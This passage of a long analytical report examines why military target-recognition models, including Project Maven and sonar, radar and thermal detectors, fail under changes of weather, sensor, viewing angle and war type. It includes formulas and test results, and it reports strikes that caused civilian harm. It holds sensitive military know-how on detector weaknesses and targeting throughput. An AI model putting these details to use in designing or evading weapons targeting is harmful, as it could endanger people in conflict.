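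The figures that NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, has given measure speed, and a faster model could still miss tanks in snow. He told The Cipher Brief that latency, the delay in producing detections, had improved by 80% in a year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that one targeting cell in an exercise cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes.

### Experiments that change only the weather

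An experiment can keep the target the same while varying the weather. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) present a dataset built for this purpose at the German Aerospace Center. The dataset is for cameras that watch for unwelcome drones over cities, so the target is a drone.

One drone dataset contains frames from 15 computer-generated video sequences, rendered again in spring or summer, autumn and winter. It includes rain and fog in every season, snow in winter and falling leaves in autumn, mostly at both light and heavy strength. The drone's path, the camera and the buildings stay the same, so a rainy frame has a counterpart in clear weather. The full dataset has 55,187 labelled images.

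Pairing makes the measurement more precise. Let b be the share of drones that a detector finds in clear weather but misses in rain, and c the share that it misses in clear weather but finds in rain. Then:

loss of recall = b − c

standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

Suppose that, over 1,000 independent pairs, b is 12% and c is 2%. Recall has fallen by 10 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points. If recall fell from 90% to 80% on two unrelated sets of 1,000 images, the standard error would be 1.6 points, and the evaluator would need nearly twice as many images to match the paired test. (With correlated video frames, both errors would be larger.)

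Lenhard and colleagues also trained detectors on the weather images, and the detectors then missed fewer drones and raised fewer false alarms on real recordings. The images helped most when combined with a general set of synthetic drone images. The real recordings included two places filmed in both summer and winter from the same camera position, which separates the effect of the season from that of the scene.

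The evidence is weaker for rain and falling snow. Lenhard and colleagues surveyed the public recordings they tested on and found little or no visible precipitation. Some drone datasets are described as including rainy or snowy conditions, but most of the images show only grey skies or snow on the ground. An evaluator who filters a test set by the tag "snow" could therefore measure performance on snow-covered ground and learn almost nothing about performance in snowfall.

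A labelling error can also look like a drop in performance caused by new terrain. The landmine dataset that Lekhak and colleagues revised contains two types of mine, and the original release swapped their codes in the American images. Correcting the codes raised the average score of the YOLOv8 family of detectors on those images by about 25 percentage points, a gap that someone testing on the original labels could have attributed to the American terrain. The score, mAP@50, combines precision and recall across thresholds and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

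Other mine datasets vary the conditions on purpose. AMLID, which Lekhak and colleagues review, has images of 21 inert imitation mines taken from four altitudes, in two seasons and in three kinds of light. A developer can use it to compare summer with winter, but it does not fully cover unfamiliar regions and soils. In the earlier drone experiment with PFM-1 mines, detection got worse when plants covered part of a mine or soil partly buried it.

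### Why simulated weather is only a partial test

Most armed forces have far more clear images than foggy ones, so evaluators often add fog to clear images by computer. They can then increase the fog until the model fails. Whether the model would fail at the same point in real fog depends on what the simulation includes.

The haze formula needs the distance to every object in the picture, which an ordinary photograph does not record. If visibility is 1 km, a truck 400 metres away keeps about 21% of its contrast (its brightness difference from the ground), and one at 1 km keeps 2%. If a tester adds uniform grey haze to the whole photograph at a level suited to the nearer truck, the farther one will have about ten times too much contrast.

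Lenhard and colleagues point out that rain streaks drawn over a real photograph have no physical connection to the scene's geometry or light, and that they often look conspicuous and shift the image's colours. A detector tested on such images may fail because of these artefacts yet do better in real rain, or it may pass because the images lack something that real rain would add.

Rendering the whole scene in three dimensions deals with distance and light, but it still requires choices. Lenhard and colleagues adjusted the brightness of the raindrops separately for each sequence until they looked plausible. For bad weather, they also dimmed the sun, muted the colours and thickened the clouds. This is more realistic than adding streaks alone, but it means that a drop in recall between a clear frame and its rainy counterpart measures the combined effect of the rain and these other changes.

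Their simulation leaves out droplets on the lens, which could matter a good deal at sea. Some military boats have only one camera, and Manson told The Wire China that even a drop of ocean spray can interfere with tracking on these boats. A second lens might solve the problem, but a test with a dry virtual camera would not show that the problem exists.

Thermal images are even harder to alter after the fact. Rain cools a hull and wets the soil, which can change when thermal crossover occurs. Blurring a thermal image from a dry day doesn't reproduce these temperature changes. Uzun and colleagues simulated turbulence by distorting the geometry of thermal images, and found that training on several strengths of simulated turbulence improved detection on both distorted and undistorted test images. The distortion in the test images was also simulated, so the gain in real turbulence could differ.

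Weather also changes what people do. Crews may park under trees to stay dry or keep their engines running in the cold, and vehicles leave deep tracks in mud. A filter applied to footage from a sunny day cannot add these changes. Simulated weather is most useful for finding conditions in which a model might fail, so that testers can then try to film in them.

### The seabed as terrain

Navies that hunt mines face the same problem under water. A side-scan sonar, towed behind a ship or carried by an underwater vehicle, sends sound to both sides and forms an image from the echoes. A mine on flat sand gives a bright echo with a dark acoustic shadow behind it. The shadow's length is:

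shadow = x × h / (H − h)

Here x is the horizontal distance from the sonar to the mine, h is the mine's height and H is the sonar's height above the seabed. With the sonar 10 metres up, a mine half a metre high casts a 2.1-metre shadow at a distance of 40 metres. If the mine sinks halfway into mud, the shadow shrinks to 1 metre. A model trained on smooth sand could therefore miss half-buried mines. It could also raise more false alarms on a rougher bed, where sand ripples and rocks cast their own shadows.

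*Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) describes an earlier survey that lists acoustic shadows and uneven resolution among the basic difficulties of sonar recognition and calls for more varied and balanced data. Such data are scarce, so researchers have looked for ways to adapt a model using only a few images.

*Mine-JEPA* (2026) describes a sonar model pre-trained on only 1,170 unlabelled images. In tests with two and three classes, the model matched or outperformed DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. But extra sonar training could make stronger pre-trained models worse if applied carelessly. A navy that quickly retrains a model for a new seabed would therefore need to test it again before use. The experiment used small patches already cut from the sonar image, so it did not measure how often the model would raise a false alarm while searching a whole stretch of seabed.

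A harder test keeps entire sites out of training. *BenthicDINO* (2026) describes a model pre-trained on natural seabed with few or no man-made objects, then tested on shipwrecks in Lake Huron recorded by a different sonar. The benchmark covers 28 wreck sites and puts all surveys of a given wreck in either the training half or the test half. The model still outperformed models trained with full access to the benchmark's training images and labels. This result is encouraging for the transfer of sonar models to new places, but a shipwreck is usually much larger than a mine, and all the sites lie in one freshwater lake.

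## Changes of sensor, platform and viewing angle

A model can also fail over familiar terrain in good weather if the sensor or its viewing angle changes. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described such a failure in an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although its confidence in its answers was 90%.

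Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and Defense One gives no separate result for any of them. Three factors with two values each make eight combinations, and Simpson described only two. Running the program on oblique views from the second sensor, with the number of missiles unchanged, would have shown how much the new sensor alone reduced performance.

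Simpson gave no sample size either. If the program got 5 of 20 images right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be 9% to 49%, and if it got 100 of 400 right, the interval would be 21% to 30%. Either way, the program was badly overconfident. It is also unclear whether "right" meant finding a missile, counting the missiles or naming their type.

### Pixels on target

How large a target appears in an image depends on the optics as well as the distance:

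pixels on target = target length × focal length / (range × pixel size)

Pixel size is the width of one light-sensitive element on the sensor chip. In an image from a thermal camera with a 100 mm lens and a pixel size of 12 micrometres, a 7-metre tank viewed side-on from 2 km away is 7 × 0.1 / (2,000 × 0.000012), or about 29 pixels long. At 5 km it is about 12 pixels long. In an image from a daylight camera with a 100 mm lens and 3.5-micrometre pixels, the tank would be 100 pixels long at 2 km.

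Software can remove that advantage, because many detectors shrink each frame to a fixed size, often 640 pixels across. If the daylight camera's frame is 1,920 pixels wide, the tank is only 33 pixels long after resizing.

Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, measured how target size affects a detector that looks for small drones in thermal video:

| Area of the box around the drone | Share of drones missed |
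|---|---|
| Under 8 × 8 pixels | 70.5% |
| 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 | 45.2% |
| 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 | 34.3% |
| 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 | 69.0% |

The smallest drones are narrower than one 8-pixel cell of the detector's finest internal grid, so better training may not help much. The detector probably does poorly on the largest drones because its training data contained few of them. They make up at most 1% of the labelled drones in the dataset. A sharper sensor or a closer approach can therefore make a model perform worse if all its training images show targets from farther away.

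A change of altitude has a similar effect. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 simulated distortions to daylight images taken from above and tested eight detectors built on foundation models. Changing the scale of the image lowered detection scores by 11 to 17 points, and for seven of the eight detectors it lowered the score more than any other distortion did. ScaleMAE's score fell the most, although its pre-training was meant to prepare it for different pixel sizes.

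Moving the sensor from the ground to the air is a bigger change. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that one standard detector scored 50% lower on a drone benchmark than on ground-level photographs, and another 30% lower on a different aerial benchmark. The survey attributes the drop to altitude and camera characteristics, but the benchmarks also contain different objects.

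### Viewing angle in camera images

An image from directly above a tank shows its roof and hatches, while one from the side shows its wheels, tracks and the profile of its gun. In the side view, a wall or a tree may also hide half the hull.

The cleanest measurement of this effect comes from buildings. Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *SpaceNet MVOI*, used 27 images of Atlanta that one satellite took within five minutes, at angles from 8° to 54° off vertical. The season, the sun and the buildings were the same in every image. They trained a network called TernausNet on one range of angles and tested it on the others. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect detector:

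| Angle of test images from vertical | Trained up to 25° | Trained between 25° and 40° | Trained at 40° or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Between 25° and 40° | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 40° or more | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The score of the network trained on near-vertical views fell from 0.59 to 0.04 on the most slanted ones. Slanted images are also harder in themselves, since a network trained on them scored only 0.27. Training on slanted images would therefore still leave about 0.32 of the 0.55 fall, and the mismatch between training and test angles caused the other 0.23.

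Simpson's program moved in the opposite direction, from oblique to near-vertical images. In Atlanta, the network trained on oblique images and tested on near-vertical ones scored 0.13, even though near-vertical images are easier. A change of angle can therefore make a model fail even when the sensor stays the same, but this doesn't show that angle caused the Air Force program's failure.

Slanted satellite images also have larger pixels on the ground, up to 1.67 metres compared with 0.46 metres near the vertical. To check whether this explained the loss of performance, Weir and colleagues reduced every image to 1.67 metres and retrained on all angles. The average score fell only from 0.43 to 0.41. This control is valid for buildings, but resolution would matter far more for vehicles, because a 7-metre tank would be only about four pixels long at 1.67 metres.

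Some of the loss comes from the labels. Annotators outlined each building's footprint on the most vertical image, and in a slanted view the roof appears displaced from that footprint by roughly:

displacement = height × tan(angle from vertical)

In an image taken at 50° from vertical, the roof of a 10-metre building appears about 12 metres away from its footprint. A network could outline the roof perfectly and still be marked wrong if the labels show footprints. *DragOSM* (2025), a study of building outlines, found that on slanted images the F1 score of UNet, a common network, was 13.7% higher for roofs than for footprints. The gap was 4.2% for PolyFootNet, which predicts the roof and its displacement separately.

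A view depends on the directions of the camera and the sun as well as the angle from vertical. Networks trained on north-facing views of Atlanta did particularly badly on south-facing ones, where shadows fell differently. A test report that gives only "30° off vertical" omits both directions.

Vertical views are often unavailable when they are most needed. The first clear high-resolution public satellite image of San Juan after Hurricane Maria was taken at almost 52° off vertical. Air defences can similarly force a reconnaissance aircraft to view its target from a distance and at an angle.

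*More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) found the same advantage for vertical views in drone images. Detectors tested on images from heights of 30, 60 and 100 metres consistently did better with the camera pointing straight down than with it tilted at 30°.

Software that uses a model's output may make its own assumptions about viewing angle. *Points, Not Pixels* (2026) estimated how full oil tanks were from points that a model had located on the rim and the shadow. Feeding the same points into a formula that assumes a vertical view raised the error from 0.013 to 0.093 of a full tank, an increase that testing the point detector alone would not have revealed.

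### Depression angle in radar images

In a radar image, the depression angle changes both the shadow and the pattern of bright points. The 3-metre-tall truck that cast an 11-metre shadow at 15° would cast a 1.7-metre shadow at 60°. Tall parts also lean towards the radar in the image, and more so at steeper angles.

Shaya measured the cost on the 40 civilian vehicle types of ATRNet-STAR, which come at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Each network trained on one, two or three of these angles and was tested on the rest. Every network received 230 images per vehicle type, however many angles they covered, so an extra angle never meant extra data. Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle:

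| Gap to nearest training angle | One training angle | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 57.9% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| 30° | 39.3% | 36.8% | – |
| 45° | 26.0% | – | – |

The averages over all networks were 57%, 39% and 26%. A network trained at a single angle got 83–89% of held-out images from that angle right.

Training on more angles did not help, because each added angle left fewer images at 30°, the most useful training angle. A network trained only at 30° was right on 71.0% of images at 45°. Adding 60° as a second training angle, so that the test angle lay between the two, gave 71.3%. Adding 15° instead reduced accuracy to 63.9%.

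Individual results varied widely around the averages. With a gap of 15°, they ranged from 37% to 72.5%, and 60° was the hardest angle to transfer to. Shaya suspects that shadows and bright points change fastest at steep angles, but did not test this.

With a larger budget, extra angles might be worth having, but more images from the same angle seem to have limited value. Liu and colleagues trained on all 24,361 images taken at 15°, about three times as many as Shaya used. Their best network scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. Shaya's network trained at 15° scored 54.6%, 41.0% and 22.4% at the same angles. The training methods differed, but tripling the data does not seem to have improved the score at 60°.

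The direction from which the radar views the vehicle matters at least as much. When Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on one-sixth of the viewing directions and tested them on the rest, the best network was right 29.0% of the time. An army that has recorded an enemy launcher only from the front has a similar gap in its data.

### When some vehicles lack images at the test angle

A real reference library usually covers some vehicles well and others poorly, and an angle is rarely missing for all of them. Shaya imitated this by giving 30 of the 40 types images at two angles and the other ten images at only one. The total number of images per type was the same. Shaya tested on the angle that the ten lacked, and repeated the experiment with different groups of ten until every type had been among the ten.

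| Training angle of the incomplete types → test angle | Accuracy on a type when no type has the test angle | Accuracy when only the other 30 have it | Accuracy on those 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Filling most of the library made the network worse at recognising the vehicles still missing from it. At the widest gap, it assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 well-covered types, compared with about 75% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. The network probably learned a shortcut, treating the look of a 60° image as evidence for those 30 types because no others appear at 60° in the training data.

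An overall score hides the harm. With equal numbers of each type, accuracy at 60° would be 53.7% (0.75 × 68.6% + 0.25 × 9.0%), which looks like a large improvement on 22.4%. If the test set has the same gaps as the library, the evaluator will measure 68.6%.

The consequences could be serious in war, because an army can photograph its own vehicles from every side but has to rely on whatever images it can get of the enemy's. A model with such a library might label an enemy vehicle as one of the army's own. Shaya's remedy works with the existing network. The angle of a radar image is always known, so the system can compare it with the angle of the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst when the difference is large.

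### Radar band and polarisation

A radar's wavelength determines which details it responds to. ATRNet-STAR's X-band and Ku-band radars have wavelengths of 3.1 and 2.1 cm. By a common rule, ground looks rough to a radar when its bumps are higher than:

wavelength / (8 × sin(depression angle))

At 30°, a surface counts as smooth if its bumps are below 0.8 cm for the X-band radar or 0.5 cm for the Ku-band radar. Gravel with 0.6 cm bumps therefore appears smooth and dark in the X-band image but rough and brighter in the Ku-band image.

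The dataset's four polarisations are HH, VV, HV and VH. For an HH image, the radar sends and receives waves that vibrate horizontally, and for a VV image, it sends and receives waves that vibrate vertically. For HV and VH images, it sends one kind and receives the other, so surfaces that rotate the wave's vibration, such as some corners and branches, stand out.

These changes did much less damage than changes of angle. Liu and colleagues report the following for SARATR-X, the radar foundation model, and for LDSF, which also uses the phase of the radar wave:

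| Test | SARATR-X | LDSF |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random split | 96.4% | 88.2% |
| Train on X-band, test on Ku-band | 89.2% | 60.9% |
| Train on Ku-band, test on X-band | 89.1% | 64.2% |
| Train on HH, test on the other polarisations | 84.6% | 55.1% |

SARATR-X scored best in every row. Methods that use phase lost more, which Liu and colleagues attribute to phase being more sensitive to the sensor than brightness is.

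The networks in the lower rows had fewer than half as many training images as in the standard test, which may explain part of their loss. The comparison may also understate the loss to expect in the field, where a change of radar would normally mean new terrain as well. Here the training and test sets showed the same vehicles and scenes, and in the polarisation test nearly every test image has an HH near-duplicate in the training set.

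The two radars also had fairly similar wavelengths and the same bandwidth, which sets how finely a radar separates distances. A radar with a much longer wavelength or coarser resolution could cause a larger loss.

### Blur, compression and image processing

A moving camera smears the image during each exposure. Each pixel of the thermal camera in the earlier example covers 0.12 milliradians. If the camera turns at 10° per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, it sweeps through 1.7 milliradians and produces a smear about 15 pixels long, which is half the length of the tank at 2 km. Uncooled thermal sensors also leave a trail in the image, because each pixel takes time to warm and cool.

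In Li and colleagues' tests, simulated motion blur lowered the eight detectors' scores by 5 to 8 points, and compression lowered them by 4 to 9. The loss depended heavily on the task. With blur, SatMAE++ lost only 6 points when detecting objects, but 62 when naming the type of scene, such as a port. The testers chose the strength of the blur, so these figures are more useful for ranking weaknesses than for predicting how far scores would fall on a particular aircraft.

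Processing inside the camera can hide a target that the sensor has recorded. A thermal sensor measures thousands of levels of heat, and the camera usually compresses them to 256 shades of grey. In the simplest method, the coldest point in the frame becomes 0 and the hottest 255:

shade = 255 × (temperature − coldest) / (hottest − coldest)

Suppose a scene runs from 10 °C to 30 °C and a tank is 2 °C warmer than the ground, a difference of about 26 shades. If a fire at 300 °C enters the frame, that difference shrinks to less than 2 shades, and the tank nearly disappears although neither its temperature nor the ground's has changed. Most cameras use more elaborate methods, but these also adjust each frame to its content. Lenhard and colleagues show a detector losing a drone just after such a change in contrast, although the drone was still visible.

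Some thermal cameras also replace grey with artificial colours. Detectors trained on three sets of greyscale thermal video did very poorly on a coloured set, with mAP below 0.1. This is the combined measure of precision and recall used earlier for mines, but here a detection needs only a quarter overlap with the labelled box to count. Colour may not be the main cause, because the coloured images came from one drone filming another, while many of the grey ones were filmed from the ground looking up.

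Recording systems also alter the data. Many thermal videos have times, headings or aiming marks printed over the picture, and Lenhard and colleagues found that isolated characters could cause false detections. Export rules limit some thermal cameras to less than 9 frames per second. If the recorder stores the video at 25 frames per second, at least 64% of the frames are copies, which makes a test set look far larger than it is.

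### Two cameras on the same flights

A German dataset recorded in Hamburg allows a closer look at the camera itself. Two thermal cameras, a FLIR and a higher-resolution InfraTec, filmed the same drone flights at a harbour and a university campus. Lenhard and colleagues trained on the harbour and tested on the campus:

| Trained on | Tested on FLIR | Tested on InfraTec |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR | 0.625 | 0.459 |
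| InfraTec | 0.614 | 0.690 |

Training on InfraTec images and testing on FLIR images gave almost as good a score as training on FLIR images. Transfer in the opposite direction lowered the score by a third. Successful transfer from one camera to another is therefore not evidence that the reverse will work. The cameras had different positions and fields of view, so the hardware doesn't explain the whole difference.

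Training on images from the same camera did not always give the best score. A detector trained on CST Anti-UAV, a larger and more varied Chinese-made collection, scored 0.751 on the FLIR images, compared with 0.625 for one trained on the FLIR training set. The choice of training data also affected scores more than the choice of detector. On CST's test images, scores ranged from 0.131 to 0.747 depending on the training set, but only from 0.648 to 0.759 across seven detectors trained on the same data.

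Two units of the same camera can differ as well, in focus, in pixel noise and in how they drift as they warm up. The Hamburg comparison covers two makes, so it gives no estimate for this. An evaluator can allow for it by treating units as a sample. If accuracy varies between units with a standard deviation of s, and the test uses k units and n independent images spread evenly among them, then roughly:

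standard error = √(s²/k + p(1 − p)/n)

If s is 4 points, testing on 10,000 images from one camera still leaves a standard error of about 4 points for the whole fleet. Spreading the same number of images across eight cameras reduces it to about 1.4 points.

### From daylight to infrared and radar

The hardest change is to a sensor that measures a different physical property. A black tank in the sun looks dark in a daylight image but may be the brightest object in a thermal image. In a radar image, its brightness depends on how its corners reflect the signal.

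Tamazyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2025), in *GeoCrossBench*, tested how far foundation models can bridge such gaps. They took 13 models, eight made for satellite data and five general ones, and trained them further on labelled satellite images for tasks such as classifying land and mapping floods. They then tested each model on the same wavelength bands or on bands that the labelled images had not included. The scores below average several measures on a scale of 0 to 100:

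| Model | Same bands | Entirely different bands |
|---|---|---|
| DOFA (satellite data) | 61.3 | 13.2 |
| Panopticon, with its pre-trained part frozen (satellite data) | 59.4 | 22.8 |
| ViT-B (ordinary photographs) | 59.0 | 20.6 |

DOFA scored highest on familiar bands and lowest on new ones. Panopticon scored highest on new bands, but only about two points above a model pre-trained on ordinary photographs. Pre-training on satellite data has so far closed very little of the gap between familiar and new bands.

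Going from visible light to near and shortwave infrared was somewhat easier than going to radar, with a best score of 29.2 for infrared and 20.2 for radar. These infrared bands mostly record reflected sunlight, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained on visible light would perform on thermal images. The satellite pixels are 10 metres or more across, too coarse to show a tank. None of these experiments takes a vehicle detector trained on drone images and tests it on satellite images, where the same tank may cover a hundredth as many pixels.

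Adding a new sensor while keeping the old one is much safer than replacing the old one. When Tamazyan and colleagues gave ViT-B extra bands on top of those it had trained on, its average score fell only slightly, from 59.0 to 56.2. The score fell because the model had not learned to use the new bands.

Labelled images from the new sensor help more than switching to a different foundation model. On one land-classification task with 17 classes, simple classifiers trained on optical images generally had accuracy close to the 6% expected from guessing when tested on radar images. The best classifier trained on the same number of labelled radar images reached about 35%.

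## From counterinsurgency data to war between large armies

A new war can change the targets, the terrain and the sensor at once. For about twenty years, US drones filmed insurgents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Somalia and other countries, and Project Maven's first models were trained on this kind of video. In 2022, the Pentagon needed the same programme to find Russian tanks in snow.

### What the drones filmed

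Maven first aimed to detect 38 classes of object, chosen especially for the fight against Islamic State, according to TechSparx's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* (2017), a repost of a Defense Department article. The classes included people, cars and types of building, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

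These classes suited the analysts' work. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, analysts spent much of their time counting cars and people and typing the totals into spreadsheets. After a roadside bomb exploded, they could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where that person had come from. Both tasks depend on a drone that can circle for hours without being shot down. By December 2017, people had labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven, or about 3,900 per class if spread evenly.

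A war against a large army differs in several ways:

| Counterinsurgency video | War against a large army | Effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| People, pickup trucks, compounds | Tanks, artillery, air defence systems | The old test set may lack the most important classes |
| Hours of video from a circling drone | A short glimpse, or one satellite image | The model gets fewer chances to find each target |
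| A steady video link | Jamming | Frames are missing or damaged |
| Few destroyed vehicles | Wrecks beside working vehicles | Finding a tank is no longer enough |
| A few suspects at a time | Dozens of vehicles at once | Targets overlap, and analysts have less time for each |
| Land | Ships at sea | Waves, spray and the horizon replace the ground |

The loss of repeated views can matter even if the model works equally well on each image. If a model has a chance p of spotting a vehicle on each independent look, its chance of spotting it at least once in k looks is:

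1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 50% chance of spotting a vehicle in a single satellite image or drone view, five independent views from a circling drone raise the chance of spotting it at least once to 97%. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, but views from different sides come closer. A test that counts a vehicle as found if the model spots it at any point in a video therefore overstates how well the model would do on a single satellite pass.

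War between large armies may make the task easier in one respect, because a tank almost certainly belongs to an army. Insurgents drive the same pickups as their neighbours, so labelling something a "vehicle" reveals little about who is inside. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack that followed such a detection during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, which a detection test would count as a success whoever was inside. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

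### Somalia, 2017

Maven's team took its models to Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would attract less attention.

Accounts differ on the location of the first deployment. Government Executive placed it at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Maven's deputy chief, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, placed it in Africa Command, according to C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). Both describe six rounds of retraining in about a week, so they probably refer to the same deployment.

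The software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time a few days into the trial and about 80% just over a week in. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, blamed the early errors on a mismatch with the training video, which came from the Middle East. He told Government Executive that the new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in certain videos. But Shabibi reports that the first training footage came from Somalia, which would make Shanahan's explanation less convincing.

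According to Kraus, special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and even after it began to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong. This figure and the 80% may measure different things, since a model could correctly name 80% of real objects and still detect many that aren't there.

The boxes also flickered, because the software processed each frame separately. If a model detects an object in a random 60% of frames, the box appears or disappears between one frame and the next with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, which is about 12 changes a second at 25 frames per second. A model that tracks the object steadily for the first 60% of the video and then loses it would get the same score in a test that counts frames. Errors in real video are less random, but the flicker was bad enough to distract analysts, and they soon stopped using the software.

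Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside the analysts and help adjust the system. During a live raid, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom the analysts had all missed, which began to win over some sceptics.

Maven's interface had a button labelled "train AI". If the model mistook a palm tree for a person, the analyst pressed the button, and the system saved the frames before and after the mistake. Floyd told C4ISRNET that staff relabelled the frames, the developer retrained the model, and the new version could return to the field within about a day.

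This process probably corrects false alarms better than missed targets. An analyst can easily notice a box around a palm tree, but can report a missed person only after seeing that person without the model's help. Retraining on one base's video also fits the model to that base, so the 80% applies there. Floyd expected to need different models for different regions.

### Ukraine, 2022

According to *NYT* (York, 2024), a summary of New York Times reporting, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave Maven its first test in a conventional ground war between two armies. Maven had begun training models on satellite images in 2020, partly because satellites are harder than drones to shoot down or jam. Even so, its models' detection scores were only 10–30% on Ukraine's tanks and snow.

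They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, Manson told The Wire China, so they were no use for assessing battle damage. Even a model that finds every tank can have this problem. If 60 of the 100 tanks on a road are wrecks and the model reports all 100, its precision for working tanks is 40%. The test set's labels must also distinguish working tanks from wrecks, because if both are labeled "tank", this model will get a perfect score.

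The American targeting cell gathered more satellite images and pressed Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers to retrain their models overnight, as Manson describes in Bateman and Manson. Much of the new material showed the long column of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv. Detection scores slowly began to recover. By May, about ten weeks after the invasion, US forces were frequently passing Ukraine "points of interest", a phrase chosen to avoid calling them targets.

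The recovery fits Manson's explanation that the models lacked suitable training data. But a column of tanks is a narrow sample. The vehicles stood close together on one road in similar weather, so a model could learn to recognise a line of vehicles on a road instead of a tank. Such a model would score well on more images of the column but poorly on single tanks hidden in woods. Manson does not say which images produced the improved scores.

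According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven went from more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen in 2021–22. This cut also made testing much easier. If it takes 300 error-free trials to show that one model's error rate is below 1%, 24 models need 7,200 trials and 1,500 models need 450,000.

Choosing a few models from so many can itself produce misleading scores. Suppose 1,500 models are all right 50% of the time, and an evaluator tests each on its own random set of 100 images. The best 24 would average about 62% by luck alone, but 50% on new images. The review does not explain how Maven's staff made their choice, but anyone selecting models this way needs a second test set to measure the ones they chose.

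### From 267 targets a day to 1,000

On some days in 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass 70 targets to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it passed 267, according to Kraus. Maven then spread throughout the US armed forces. It now includes the Maven Smart System, a platform that displays detections and intelligence on one map and helps staff match targets to weapons.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* reports that an NGA official put the system's capacity at up to 5,000 targets a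 day with the help of large language models.

These figures show that commanders value the platform, but the counts don't distinguish right targets from wrong ones. The missile strike on the school in Minab happened on the same day as the first 1,000 strikes. Maven's computer-vision models are also only one of the platform's sources. It drew on 179 data feeds in 2024, and people review the detections, so a successful operation reveals little about how many targets the models found on their own.

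Manson writes that Colonel Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, deliberately sent minimally tested systems into wars. He argued that AI could improve only on the battlefield, and that soldiers would learn to trust it there. The deployments in Somalia and Ukraine partly support his argument, because both exposed faults that earlier development had not fixed. But the first users receive a model whose error rate in their war is unknown. In Somalia they could unplug it, but a force that depends on it in the opening days of a larger war may not be able to.

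### Maven's models on maritime drones

In 2023, the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train models to detect them. It hoped to put the models on drones that could find their own targets if jamming cut their links to operators, for instance in a war over Taiwan.

The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials demonstrated this to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in 2025. However, Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones" (Bateman and Manson). She blames the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, late delivery of the algorithms, and bureaucratic infighting. Drone makers also preferred their own models, although she understands that those were built with less data.

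Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it, despite an enormous amount of data. A lack of images is therefore not the main reported cause of the shortfall.

A boat's viewpoint adds a difficulty that satellite images cannot test. From a camera 2 metres above the water, the horizon is about 5 km away, and beyond it the sea hides the lower part of a ship:

hidden height in metres ≈ ((distance in km − 5) / 3.57)²

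At 15 km, about 8 metres of the ship are out of sight, which can be most of its hull. A test for a drone boat therefore needs images taken from near the waterline at several distances.

Some of Manson's sources argue that errors matter less at sea, because a missed shot hits water and civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone. The argument depends on how many leave. Suppose a model labels 90% of warships correctly and mistakes 5% of merchant ships for warships. If 50 of each are present, 95% of its "warship" labels are right. With 10 warships and 500 merchant ships, only 26% of those labels are right, so relying on the 95% test result in a busy strait would be dangerous.

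### Lancets and Ukrainian attack drones

Russia and Ukraine have both tried to use machine vision to guide attack drones through jamming. Usually, an operator chooses a target, and the drone stores an image of it and steers towards it even if the radio link fails. This is easier than finding and identifying a target without an operator.

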